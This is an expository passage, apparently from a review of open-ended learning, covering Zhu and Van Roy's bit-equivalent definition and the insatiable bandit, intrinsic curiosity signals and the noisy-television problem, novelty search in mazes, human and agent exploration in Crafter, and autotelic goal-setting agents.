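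Having infinitely many actions doesn't guarantee open-endedness either. Suppose the actions' average payoffs are independent draws from the same distribution, so that trying one action reveals nothing about the rest. After T steps, the agent has tried at most T actions and has no reason to prefer one untried action to another. Identifying the best of those it has tried takes at most log₂ T bits, which is less than 20 bits after a million steps. Doubling T raises this limit by only one bit, so the information that improves reward can't grow in proportion to T.

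### The insatiable bandit

Zhu and Van Roy's example of an open-ended environment is the "insatiable linear bandit". It has infinitely many components, and at each step the agent switches on any finite number of them. The agent's reward is the sum of those components' values plus random noise. The values are fixed but unknown, and the prior for each is a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation 1.

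In the kitchen, the components could be optional chores, such as warming the plates or putting the spices in alphabetical order. Most of them annoy the household, but about 16% are welcome. Every evening, the household gives the robot one score for everything it did that day. A chore that the robot has never tried costs 1 point on average. Once the robot knows a chore's value, it can do the chore only if the value is positive, which adds on average

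η = φ(1) − Φ(−1) ≈ 0.242 − 0.159 ≈ 0.083

points a day, where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. Trying a chore therefore pays for itself in about 12 days.

If the scores had no noise, the robot could try one new chore each day and keep the good ones. After t days, its expected score for the next day would be 0.083t − 1, or about 82 after 1,000 days. The chores' values are as unrelated to each other as the payoffs in the previous example, but the robot can do many chores on the same day. Each good chore it finds therefore adds to the total from the earlier ones, whereas a gambler who finds a better lever stops using the old one.

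High scores also require a lot of information. If the robot does x chores on average, it loses x points on them before it uses anything it knows about them. Zhu and Van Roy prove that I nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits) can add at most √(2Ix) points. The net score is therefore at most √(2Ix) − x, which is largest when x = I/2, where it equals I/2. Every point of expected reward thus takes at least 2 nats, or about 2.9 bits. The robot's expected score of 82 has a bit-equivalent of at least 237 bits, and this lower bound rises steadily as the robot adds chores.

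### Growing the target of learning

Standard algorithms fail in this environment. Thompson sampling, one of the best known, draws a plausible value for each unknown from the agent's current beliefs, then acts as if those values were true. Russo and colleagues give an example with two well-tested actions that succeed about 60% and 40% of the time, and a third that the agent has barely tried but expects to succeed 40% of the time. Thompson sampling picks the first action with a probability of about 0.82 and the third, which might be the best, with a probability of about 0.18. It almost never picks the second, because that action is almost certainly not the best.

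In the insatiable bandit, about 16% of the values the agent draws for untried components are positive, so it tries to switch on infinitely many components at once, which the rules forbid. Restricting the agent to a long but finite list doesn't help, because its expected loss grows with the length of the list. With 1,000 untried chores, the robot would do about 159 on the first day and expect to lose about 159 points.

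Restricting the robot to a short, fixed list of chores avoids the losses but limits how much it can learn. A robot that only ever considers the first 100 chores can choose among 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, so its bit-equivalent never exceeds 100 bits. Its expected score never exceeds 8.3.

The solution is to keep lengthening the list. Zhu and Van Roy use a learning target, which is a limited part of the possible knowledge about the environment that the agent tries to learn first. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *The Value of Information When Deciding What to Learn*, give the example of learning Go on a mobile phone, where settling for a weaker strategy that takes far less learning may be sensible. In the insatiable bandit, the target is the values of the first m components, and m grows.

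The algorithm, truncated Thompson sampling, runs in periods of 1, 2, 4, 8 steps and so on. In a period of n steps, it applies Thompson sampling to the first αn components, rounded down but never fewer than one, where α is a small constant. Longer periods give the agent time to learn about more components. Total reward eventually grows at least in proportion to T², so the average bit-equivalent grows at least in proportion to T. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that no agent can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. Their proof's conditions on α allow only about one component for every 18,000 steps in a period, though a faster schedule may well work.

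### Bounded rewards and rare jackpots

The insatiable bandit's rewards have no upper limit, but an environment with bounded rewards can also be open-ended. In a variant of the bandit, the reward is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where x is the total of the chosen components, so it always lies between 0 and 1. As the expected reward rises from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999, the lower bound on the information needed rises by about 6.6 bits each time. An agent whose expected reward approaches 1 exponentially therefore needs an amount of information that grows in proportion to time.

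This result weakens Zhu and Van Roy's case against the earlier definitions. The agent in their proof, which learns one component per step without noise, is within 0.00004 of the maximum reward after 200 steps. It can go on learning forever, but everything it learns after that raises its reward per step by less than 0.00004 in total, which the household would not notice. The definition guarantees that reward depends on ever more information, but not that the improvement is large enough to matter.

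Using expected reward creates another difficulty. In *Exploration Unbound*, an earlier paper from the same group, Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy (2024) describe a student who doesn't know the digits of π and guesses the first k of them each day. A teacher rewards the student if the whole guess is correct and penalizes the student otherwise, by amounts that increase with k. In the formal version, the student guesses the start of a random sequence of positive whole numbers. Arumugam and colleagues prove that an agent is not optimal if it always explores or if it stops exploring. For one version, in which guessing k numbers correctly earns a reward of 2ᵏ and the numbers average 4, they conjecture that over a long enough period the best agent explores about half the time.

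This game isn't open-ended by Zhu and Van Roy's definition, even though there is always another number to learn, with a larger reward for learning it, and the student has to keep learning to do well. The reason is that the game's bit-equivalent is zero at every level of reward. Each number carries about 3.2 bits, so a choice that always gives the first 10 numbers gets a reward of 1,024 and carries about 32 bits. But a choice that gives the first 30 numbers correctly one time in a million, and otherwise makes the empty guess for a reward of 1, gets an average reward of over 1,000 and carries only about 0.0001 bits. Larger but rarer rewards bring the number of bits arbitrarily close to zero. Requiring the agent to reach a reward reliably, instead of on average, might fix this, but it would be a different definition.

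### What the definition takes for granted

Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge that their definition covers only bandits, and call extending it to environments that have states or change over time an important next step. The restriction excludes most of the problems that motivate open-ended learning. In a bandit, every action is available at every step and has no lasting effects, but a robot that cracks a jar today can't open it tomorrow, and skills often have to be learned in order.

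They also acknowledge that someone has to give their algorithm its sequence of targets. For the chores, this means deciding how quickly to lengthen the list. In a less orderly environment, it could mean deciding what is worth learning next, which is much of what an open-ended learner should do for itself. Arumugam and Van Roy partly address this with a method that computes targets automatically once the designer sets one number that balances performance against ease of learning. Arumugam and colleagues tested a related method on a small version of the π game with only two digits. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed up to 90 guesses to find both digits, while the agent that chose its own targets needed at most 20 because it could learn one digit at a time. Neither result shows that an agent could keep choosing larger targets indefinitely.

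The definition also takes the reward as given, so it is useless for an agent that receives none. The argument about unanticipated tasks weakens it less than one might expect, because a single source of reward scores every combination of components and no task needs its own reward function. For example, the household doesn't need to foresee which chores it will like, as long as it can give an honest score each evening.

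The list of chores is a bigger problem. Before the robot starts, the designers need a prior that covers every component it will ever try, including the wire clamp if "release the clamp" is on the list. They don't need to know whether a chore is worth doing, but they have to represent it as a possibility. In the terms used earlier for tasks, the insatiable bandit provides endless new instances but no new kinds. The prior also makes open-endedness depend on an observer again, this time the designer. A designer who already knew the value of every component would have no uncertainty about θ, so every bit-equivalent would be zero and the same environment would not be open-ended.

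### Four definitions compared

The table applies this definition and the three earlier ones to four cases. Doncieux and colleagues require an unbounded sequence of rewarded tasks that nobody knows in advance, Sigaud and colleagues require endless novelty to an observer, and Hughes and colleagues require novelty and learnability. The random walk in the table is the running total of coin tosses, and the television stays on one noisy channel.

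For the insatiable bandit, the observer watches the robot that tries one chore a day without noise, and the artifacts are the robot's lists of chores worth keeping. If the observer predicts whether each chore will be on the list, each chore still to be tested adds about 0.13 to the expected squared error. The error for the list on day T, predicted on day t, is therefore about 0.13(T − t), the same form as the error for the running total. In every case, at least two of the four definitions disagree.

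| Case | Rewarded tasks (2018) | Novelty (2023) | Novelty and learnability (2024) | Bit-equivalent (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting agent | No, its designers can list every task | Yes, for an undemanding observer | No, once the observer has spotted the pattern | No, it needs no information about its environment |
| Random walk | No, it has no tasks | Yes, if every new total counts | Yes, with squared error | No, there is no choice to improve |
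| Noisy television | No, it has no tasks | Only if every different number counts as new | No, later numbers are no harder to predict | No, there is no choice to improve |
| Insatiable bandit | No, it is a single task | Yes, if each longer list counts as new | Yes, with squared error on the lists | Yes |

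## Curiosity as a reward for novelty, surprise or progress

The robot that tries one chore a day relies on the household's score each evening. If the household goes away for a month, the robot gets no scores and has no reason to work out how the pantry latch opens instead of facing the wall. Researchers have proposed several replacement signals that the robot can compute from its own records, and often call all of them curiosity. But the signals reward different things, and a robot that follows the wrong one may spend the month watching television.

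### What each signal measures

In 2007, Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan proposed a typology of intrinsic reward signals, which *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* summarises. In this typology, knowledge-based signals depend on how well the agent can model its environment, for example on how much its predictions improve. Competence-based signals depend on how well the agent can do things, such as reach goals it has set itself. Most of what people call curiosity is knowledge-based.

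Novelty measures how rarely the agent has met something before. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, counting the present visit, a common novelty bonus is

1 / √N(s)

A novelty reward of 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited a state, is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. If exact states rarely repeat, the reward can instead increase with how different a state is from those in the agent's memory.

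Surprise measures how badly the agent predicted what happened. If the agent's model gives the next state s′ a probability p(s′ | s, a) after action a in state s, the surprise in bits is

−log₂ p(s′ | s, a)

An outcome with a probability of 1/2 gives a reward of one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 gives a reward of ten bits. Many systems use the squared prediction error as the reward instead.

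Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, observe that many studies use "novelty" and "surprise" more or less interchangeably, although the words mean very different things. According to *Novelty is not surprise*, surprise depends on what the agent expected after a particular action in a particular state, while novelty depends only on how rarely the state has occurred. For example, when a robot enters a room for the first time, a blank wall there is novel but not surprising. If the robot has opened a jar a hundred times and the lid won't turn, that is surprising even though the jar is familiar.

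Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs. Let b(θ) be the probability the agent gives to each hypothesis θ about how the world works, and b′(θ) the probability after the observation. The gain, summed over all hypotheses, is

Σ b′(θ) log₂ [b′(θ) / b(θ)]

An outcome can be surprising without any information gain. A robot that knows a coin is fair learns nothing about the coin from the next toss, though it can't predict how the coin will land.

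Learning progress is the rate at which the agent's errors fall. If ē(t) is the average recent prediction error at time t, the progress over an interval τ is

ē(t − τ) − ē(t)

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed both surprise and progress as rewards in 1991. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that his original version of curiosity used prediction error directly as the reward. In random environments, an agent could collect this reward forever without learning anything, so he then rewarded only errors that shrink over time.

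Rewarding drops in prediction error can also fail, because a robot that turns from a flickering screen to a blank wall lowers its error at once without learning anything. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner avoid this false progress in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (2007) with a mechanism they call Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It divides the robot's situations into regions and tracks the error in each region separately, so the robot compares its error on a latch only with its earlier errors in similar situations.

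Empowerment measures how much the agent's actions determine what happens next. It is the largest mutual information between action and next state that any way of choosing actions could produce:

max over p(a) of I(S′; A | s)

A knob with four positions, each with its own reliable effect, gives an agent log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If all four positions do the same thing, or if each has a random effect, the knob gives none.

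### A wall, a television and a latch

Suppose the robot has three things to attend to. The first is a wall it has never looked at, but it knows from other walls that this one is blank and will stay blank. The second is a television showing a grid of 100 squares, and the robot knows that each square is black or white at random in every new picture. The third is a latch with 20 places where the robot can push, some of which open the pantry door. The robot thinks any place it hasn't tried is equally likely to open the door or not, but one push shows whether it does. The door swings shut after every push.

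The table shows the average reward the next try would give at the start, after ten tries at each activity, and after a hundred. Ten tries at the latch cover ten different places, and a hundred cover every place five times. The latch's figures are averages over all 20 places. Learning progress is the fall in average surprise over the last ten tries. The robot computes empowerment from its own model, and the figures are for a case where the first ten places include at least one that opens the door and one that doesn't.

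| Signal | Wall (start, midway, end) | Television | Latch | Activity selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1, 0.30, 0.10 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0.85, 0.41 | Any at the start, then the television |
| Surprise (bits) | 0, 0, 0 | 100, 100, 100 | 1, 0.5, 0 | The television throughout |
| Information gain (bits) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | The latch, until the robot knows it |
| Learning progress (bits) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0 | None at the start, then the latch, then none |
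| Empowerment (bits) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | None at the start, then the latch for good |

When rewarded for surprise, the robot stays at the television for the whole month. It does the same when rewarded for novelty, because the same picture will almost never come up twice. If the robot instead counted "looking at the television" as a single state, the novelty reward for watching it would be 0.30 midway through the month and 0.10 at the end, the same as for the wall. The latch would give the highest reward at both points.

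A robot rewarded for information gain chooses the latch, but the reward fades as it learns how the latch works. If the robot also had to learn that the television's squares were random, watching them would bring a small reward at first and less with each look. Rewarding learning progress eventually leads to the same behaviour, but it starts more slowly because the robot has to choose at random until it has tried something and there is a fall in error to measure. Once the robot has mastered the latch, novelty still gives some reward for it, but only empowerment gives as much as it did midway through learning. A robot driven by empowerment alone would have a good reason to stay near things it can control, and little reason to look for new ones once it had found the best.

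### Novelty search in deceptive mazes

A child-proof cap comes off only if someone first presses it down, which seems to shut it tighter. A robot rewarded for every millimetre it lifts the cap may therefore never learn to press. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such problems deceptive, because a measure of progress towards the goal leads the search into a dead end.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested whether a search could do better by ignoring the goal. A simulated robot had to get through a maze in a fixed time, using six distance sensors and a rough compass that pointed to the exit. An evolutionary algorithm bred the neural networks that steered it. One version of the algorithm favoured the robots that finished nearest the exit. The other, novelty search, favoured those that finished far from where other robots had finished. The score of a robot x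 was its average distance from its k nearest neighbours μ₁ to μₖ, taken from the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had been highly novel:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here dist is the squared distance between two robots' final positions. As a control, a third version picked robots at random. These are the numbers of runs that produced a robot able to solve each maze:

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to the exit | Random choice |
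|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for the search that rewarded closeness to the exit. In the hard maze, which had dead ends near the exit, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing at random.

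Removing two walls from the maze took away nearly all of novelty search's advantage. A robot could then finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty had been a good guide because the walls left few places to finish, and one of them was the exit. A kitchen has walls too, but its cups can be arranged in so many ways that novelty may be a poor guide there.

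The results also depended on how the researchers described behaviour. Recording 200 positions along the route instead of only the last one made no significant difference. Dividing the maze into just 16 squares made the search about three times slower, but it still found solutions. When they described behaviour only by the robot's distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs, because it treated robots on opposite sides of the exit as doing the same thing. Novelty search can find a solution without a reward for approaching it, but Lehman and Stanley still had to check each robot against the goal to recognise a solution and stop the search.

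### Curiosity in games, and the television in the maze

Novelty search scores a robot's behaviour once, after it has finished. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, rewarded agents for surprise at every step, and for nothing else, in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. The reward was

‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

where x is the screen, φ turns a screen into a list of features, and f is a network that tries to predict the features of the next screen. The agents never received the game score. The researchers also hid the signal that a game had ended, because it can give the task away. In *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, an agent can score highly if it merely gets a point for every moment it stays alive.

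Most of the agents' scores rose anyway. Agents did best with features from a network that learned to infer which action led from one screen to the next, outscoring a random player in 75% of the Atari games. Features from a fixed random network did nearly as well, at 70%, while raw pixels did badly everywhere. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels. Two curious agents playing *Pong* kept up such long rallies that they broke the program running the game.

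Burda and colleagues attribute the success partly to how people design games. The more bricks the ball removes in *Breakout*, the more complicated the remaining pattern becomes, so the agent finds more to be curious about and scores points along the way. Dying sends it back to a full wall, which it has seen many times and can predict. In a few games, including *Ice Hockey*, surprise had little connection to score or the agent explored badly, and some curious agents did worse than a random player. The study is good evidence that curiosity can produce skill where a designer has arranged for surprises to lead to progress, but weaker evidence about places that weren't designed that way, such as a kitchen.

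The researchers then tested the television thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms, with a reward of 1 for reaching the farthest room. Agents that received only this reward never found the room, while those that also received a curiosity reward usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel, so agents could produce surprises without getting any closer to the room. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents did reach the room consistently after much longer training.

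Later work has reduced the problem without removing it. According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, agents that use visit counts reliably avoid noisy televisions in small grid worlds, but counting isn't feasible where most states are unique. Features that capture only what the agent can affect should screen out ordinary noise, but they fail when the agent can change the channel. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) proposes a reward for surprises that are unlike earlier surprises. In a maze where the agent carried the television with it, this was the only curiosity method to beat an agent without curiosity, by a moderate margin, though the television still produced more of this reward than anything else in the maze.

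People can fall into a similar trap. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 57 people moved between images on a screen by clicking one of three disks. A path through six images led to a cash prize. From the fourth image, one disk led to a set of 50 images that followed one another at random. Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew of prizes worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of the three practically impossible to reach.

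Those who had found the 2-franc prize had a reason to look for a better one, and they searched for as long in the fifth round as in the second. Even some who had found the 4-franc prize, the largest, kept visiting the random images. Afterwards, 30 of the 57 could draw the whole path from the traps to the last image before the prize, so they were not simply lost. Among models that differed only in their intrinsic reward, the one that rewarded novelty fitted most people best, ahead of those that rewarded information gain and surprise. By the fifth round it predicted over 60% of clicks, compared with 33% for guessing. Modirshanechi and colleagues compare the behaviour to flicking between channels or scrolling through social media, which offer new content each time, rather than to staring at a flickering screen.

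### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

The experiment with the images offered money, and its models didn't include empowerment. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) instead compared people and agents in Crafter, a game without any stated purpose. Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional relative of *Minecraft* in which players gather materials, make tools, find food and water, and fight off monsters. Some achievements depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and a pickaxe to mine coal. A player who dies loses all progress and starts again in a new world.

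The researchers analysed the play of 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults. They explained the controller but gave no goal and showed no score. People could play for up to 20 minutes, and the children averaged over 1,300 actions and the adults over 2,700. Four types of agent played the same game, and the three that learned had a million steps each:

- APT received a reward for entropy, meaning for spreading its visits over many different states.
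- NovelD received a large reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar states, a method that encourages information gain.
- A control agent received 1 for each achievement the first time it reached it in a life, and small rewards or penalties for changes in health.
- A random agent learned nothing.

Each learning type had 13 separately trained agents. The control agent's results showed that the training worked. It matched the adults on the average share of achievements per life and beat the other agents on most measures. The random agent came last on nearly every measure, so the intrinsic rewards helped.

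The 2025 preprint *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* compared adults, children and two intrinsically motivated agents, NovelD and APT, on five measures of exploration. Adults outscored both agents on all five measures. They outscored the children on all but breadth, which measures how completely a player gets through the easier achievements before the harder ones. NovelD did about as well as the children, except that the children covered more of the map. APT did worse than the children on everything but breadth. The agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar scores.

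Lidayan and colleagues conclude that people have more effective forms of intrinsic motivation than these agents. This may be true, but people's prior knowledge could account for much of the gap. An adult who has never seen Crafter still expects an axe to cut wood, while the agents had to learn this. Earlier experience of *Minecraft* made little difference to people's scores, but they all had a lifetime's experience of real objects such as trees, which no experiment can remove.

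The researchers also calculated how much entropy, information gain and empowerment each player had achieved. With p(s) as the share of time a player spent in state s, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

They approximated the information from an action as the logarithm of one plus the number of times the player had tried it in that state. For empowerment, they applied the formula given earlier to each state, using the results the player had seen, and added up the values. They treated anything a player hadn't tried as unpredictable, as with the untried places on the latch.

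The adults reached higher levels of entropy, information gain and empowerment than any of the trained agents, and adults who achieved more in the game scored higher on all three measures. In children, overall achievement correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain, perhaps because a child can gather a lot of information by trying actions that have no effect. The link between achievement and information gain is the least certain of the three, because the preprint had found no significant link in adults either.

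Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily throughout. The researchers suggest that agents might do best guided by entropy early on and by empowerment later. They did not test this, or train any agent on empowerment, because it takes too much computation.

These correlations would probably appear whatever people were seeking, so they are weak evidence that people seek empowerment. Total empowerment is a sum over states, and no state can make it smaller, so players who reach more states tend to have higher totals. The achievements also mark changes that the player controls. For example, a player who wanted only to survive the night would still gain empowerment by making a sword.

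APT's result is more informative about why agents fall behind. APT was trained to maximise entropy, yet it ended with lower entropy than the other learning agents. The researchers measured entropy over a short description of each situation: what the player was facing, what they were carrying and whether their health or supplies had just improved. APT worked from the whole view, in which a different arrangement of trees counts as a different state. It could therefore earn reward from differences that didn't matter, like the robot at the television.

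The recordings of what players said to themselves include goals, which none of these measures captures. Children voiced goals, such as "I need to mine some stuff", in 21% of their remarks, compared with 10% for adults. Among the ten children who talked enough to compare, those who voiced more goals also achieved more per life, with a correlation of 0.80. This evidence is weak because the sample is so small, and children who were keener to explore may simply have talked more about their plans.

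### Variety of future paths

Curiosity fades as the agent learns. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose a drive that doesn't. On their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to keep its future as varied as possible. It has no task reward, and food matters only because an agent that starves can't do anything else. The agent maximises the expected value of

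Σ γᵗ [−α ln π(aₜ | sₜ) − β ln p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)]

The first term rewards variety in the agent's actions, and the second rewards variety in their results. The constants α and β set the weight of each term.

Suppose α is 1, β is 0 and γ is 0.9, and the kitchen robot normally has four equally good actions at every step. Each step then earns a reward of ln 4, about 1.39, and an endless series of such steps has a discounted total of 13.9. A robot with a flat battery can only sit still, which earns no reward. If the battery is nearly flat, the robot could choose among the four actions for one more step and then stop, for a total of 1.39. Or it could use that step to charge, with no choice of action and so no reward, and then carry on as before. If the charge never runs out, the second option totals 0.9 × 13.9, about 12.5. The robot therefore goes to the charger, although the formula has no term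 for battery charge.

Simulated agents following this one principle produced behaviour that looks like dancing and hide-and-seek, and even a basic form of altruism. These examples show that an agent can look after itself and act purposefully without a reward for doing so, but not that it learns anything useful. A robot that waves its arm at a blank wall in 20 different ways gets the full reward for varied actions, although its empowerment there is zero. If β is above zero, the television becomes a problem again, because its random pictures also earn reward. With β at 0.1, each picture of 100 random squares earns about 6.9, five times as much as the robot's four actions.

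### Whether the designer still fixes the reward

One objection is that all these signals are still rewards, and a designer wrote the formula for each one. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* describes intrinsic motivation as "an example of an engineered reward". If so, a curious agent still depends on rewards that come from outside.

The objection is correct about the origin of the reward, but the argument about unanticipated tasks concerned rewards for particular tasks, whatever their origin. A designer can write the formula for information gain without knowing any of those tasks. The formula rewards the robot for investigating the latch until the robot understands it, and then for investigating whatever else it can still learn about, including a wire clamp that nobody foresaw. According to Singh and colleagues, evolution shaped animals' rewards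 in much the same way, yet few people would conclude that a child who takes a clock apart is working for an external reward.

The objection has more force against the designer's choice of inputs to the formula. In the hard maze, the same novelty search succeeded in 39 runs or 11, depending on how the researchers described behaviour. How well Burda's agents did depended on the features they had to predict, and APT's trouble probably came from what it counted as a different state. The kitchen robot's designers would face the same choice as an observer of its progress. Predicting the lid's angle misses the wire clamp, while predicting every pixel brings back the problem of the television. Maximum occupancy also requires someone to decide which movements count as different actions.

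A better description of the world would help with this, but none of these signals would depend on what the knowledge is for. A robot that learns 20 ways to crack a jar can gain as much information as one that learns 20 ways to open it.

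## Agents that set their own goals

A goal lets a robot treat opening a jar and cracking it as different results. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the survey by Cédric Colas and colleagues, defines a goal g as a pair:

g = (z_g, R_g)

Here z_g is a compact description of the goal, such as a position, a picture or a sentence, and R_g is a function that measures success. For the jar, z_g could be "clamp open, glass whole", and R_g could return 1 if a camera image shows both conditions and 0 otherwise. The agent needs both because its policy takes z_g as an input and learns from the output of R_g.

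An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") generates its own goals and learns to reach them. If the kitchen robot were autotelic, it would spend its month alone repeating this loop:

1. It sees a clamped jar on the counter and chooses the goal "clamp open".
2. It acts for a minute or so, using its policy for that goal, and stores a record of what happens.
3. It applies the success test to the record, which produces the rewards.
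4. It uses the rewards to improve its policy.
5. It revises its stock of goals, its success tests and its rule for choosing goals.

Engineers often supply the goal descriptions, the range of valid goals and the tests for success in advance. Colas and colleagues still call an agent autotelic if it selects its own goals. Whether an agent qualifies can therefore depend on what counts as part of it. At the start of each game, the Atari-playing program Agent57 selects how much weight to give curiosity and how much to give the score. Its designers did not describe this as setting a goal, but Colas and colleagues point out that Agent57 is autotelic if each weighting counts as a goal and the selector counts as part of the agent.

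### Choosing goals by progress

Curious agents can measure progress by how fast their prediction errors fall. An autotelic agent can instead measure how fast its competence rises, by comparing its recent success rate at a goal with an earlier one. Suppose the robot has three goals. It picks one at random 20% of the time, and otherwise picks in proportion to progress:

| Goal | Earlier success rate | Recent success rate | Progress | Share of practice |
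|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscrew a lid | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 20% |
| Release a wire clamp | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 73% |
| Toss a bottle cap so that it lands face up | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 7% |

The robot spends most of its time on the clamp, where practice is helping. Some systems prefer goals of intermediate difficulty, but that rule would favour the bottle cap, which lands face up half the time however much the robot practises. Colas and colleagues warn about this problem and suggest measuring progress to avoid it.

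Many systems use the absolute value of the change, so that the agent also practises goals it is getting worse at. If the robot's success with screw tops dropped from 0.95 to 0.70 while it worked on clamps, the change of 0.25 would lead it to practise screw tops again. Other systems multiply progress by the failure rate, to favour goals the agent is still bad at. In the example, that gives 0.55 × 0.25 = 0.1375 for the clamp and 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 for the lid, so the clamp would get 98% of the practice that isn't random.

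The table assumes that the robot knows its success rates exactly. If it estimated each rate from 20 attempts, chance alone would make the two rates for the bottle cap differ by about 0.13 on average. If progress is measured as the absolute difference between the two rates, this false progress would be half as attractive as the real progress on the clamp. Reducing the average error to 0.02 would take about 800 attempts for each estimate, so a robot with thousands of goals could spend all its time measuring its competence.

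### Goals before rewards

As Sigaud and colleagues stress, the autotelic loop reverses the order of the 2018 framework by Doncieux and colleagues, in which the robot infers its task from the rewards it receives. An autotelic robot starts from a motivation, such as novelty or progress, which leads it to choose a goal. It then computes its own reward for each step:

r = R(s, a, s′ | z_g)

This order lets a robot learn about a new goal from its past attempts at other goals. A robot that only receives rewards doesn't know what reward a different outcome would have earned unless it has already learned a good model of the reward function, but a robot with its own success test can apply the test to anything it remembers. For example, if it has stored 1,000 attempts at other goals when it first forms the goal "clamp open", it can search them for moments when the clamp sprang open by accident and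 learn from those moments at once.

The two robots also make different mistakes. The robot in the 2018 framework can misidentify what the person is rewarding. No person rewards the autotelic robot, but its test for whether it has reached a goal can be wrong. For example, if a reflection makes a closed clamp look open, the robot will get full reward for producing the reflection.

Designers still have some influence over these rewards, as they do over curiosity. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that in autotelic methods, an engineered signal or generator defines what counts as progress.

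### Extrinsic, autotelic and teachable agents

Sigaud and colleagues distinguish agents by the source of their goals. An extrinsic agent gets its goals from outside, such as from a list someone types. An autotelic agent generates them entirely by itself. A teachable agent falls between the two, because people can influence the goals it generates. Sigaud and colleagues also mention agents that learn from teachers but generate no goals of their own.

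An autotelic agent isn't necessarily open-ended. A robot could keep choosing among the same 12 positions for a cup forever, and its behaviour could stop changing once it had mastered them. Sigaud and colleagues' definition also allows an extrinsic agent to be open-ended, so by that definition an agent doesn't have to set its own goals to qualify.

Even an agent that builds goals from experience can run out of new ones. It usually expands its range by choosing among results it has already achieved, and Sigaud and colleagues report that this is most efficient at the edge of the agent's abilities. But Colas and colleagues note that agents which draw goals from past experience, or from a model trained on it, stay within the range of what they have already met. They see language as a way to go beyond that range. Their system IMAGINE combines parts of familiar instructions into new ones, much as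 a robot that knows "open the jar" and "wash the cup" could try "wash the jar". This improved exploration and generalisation. Still, a fixed vocabulary and a limit on sentence length leave a finite number of goals, and an agent that also generates new goal spaces needs an environment rich enough to derive them from.

### Goals from experience

An early method generated the success tests themselves. In *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, Meier and Mujika (2022) trained a series of neural networks that each turned an observation into a reward, and trained a policy to earn each network's reward. They ran the policy and recorded the states it visited, then switched to random actions and recorded the states just beyond. They trained the next network to give a high value to the new states and a low value to those that this policy or any earlier one had visited, so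 the next policy had to learn to reach the new states.

Meier and Mujika tested the method in a 32-by-32-square maze with a "danger zone" where most moves sent the agent back to the start. An agent moving at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ attempts on average to reach the far corner. Their agent reached it after roughly 40 rounds. Each policy built on the last in three ways, one of which was to start its attempts with the old policy in control. When the researchers removed any one of the three and trained agents on the same sequence of rewards, learning stopped after an average of 19 to 29 rounds. In other experiments, simulated bodies learned front flips and one-legged running without a reward function written for either.

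These networks test whether a goal has been reached but hardly describe the goal. A goal means "a little beyond what the last policy could reach", and people find out afterwards whether it amounts to a front flip. In the kitchen, a robot that had learned to touch the wire might next be rewarded for opening the clamp, or for knocking the jar off the counter. The method can reward a task that nobody anticipated, but it gives no reason to prefer that task to any other.

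H-GRAIL is a robot architecture that forms goals people can more easily recognise. It extends GRAIL, a system by Baldassarre, Mirolli and Santucci in which a simulated humanoid robot generates its own learning signal when it reaches a goal. In *A Motivational Architecture for Open-Ended Learning Challenges in Robots*, Romero, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) gave H-GRAIL no goals at the start. When something changes in the robot's view, the robot stores an image of the change as a goal. It later checks whether it has reached the goal by comparing what it sees with the stored image.

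H-GRAIL first decides whether to look for new goals or improve its competence at known ones, then chooses a goal according to recent progress. If the goal depends on other goals, such as grasping a cylinder before putting it in a box, the robot learns a sequence of sub-goals. When exploring, it favours starting points that have led to discoveries before.

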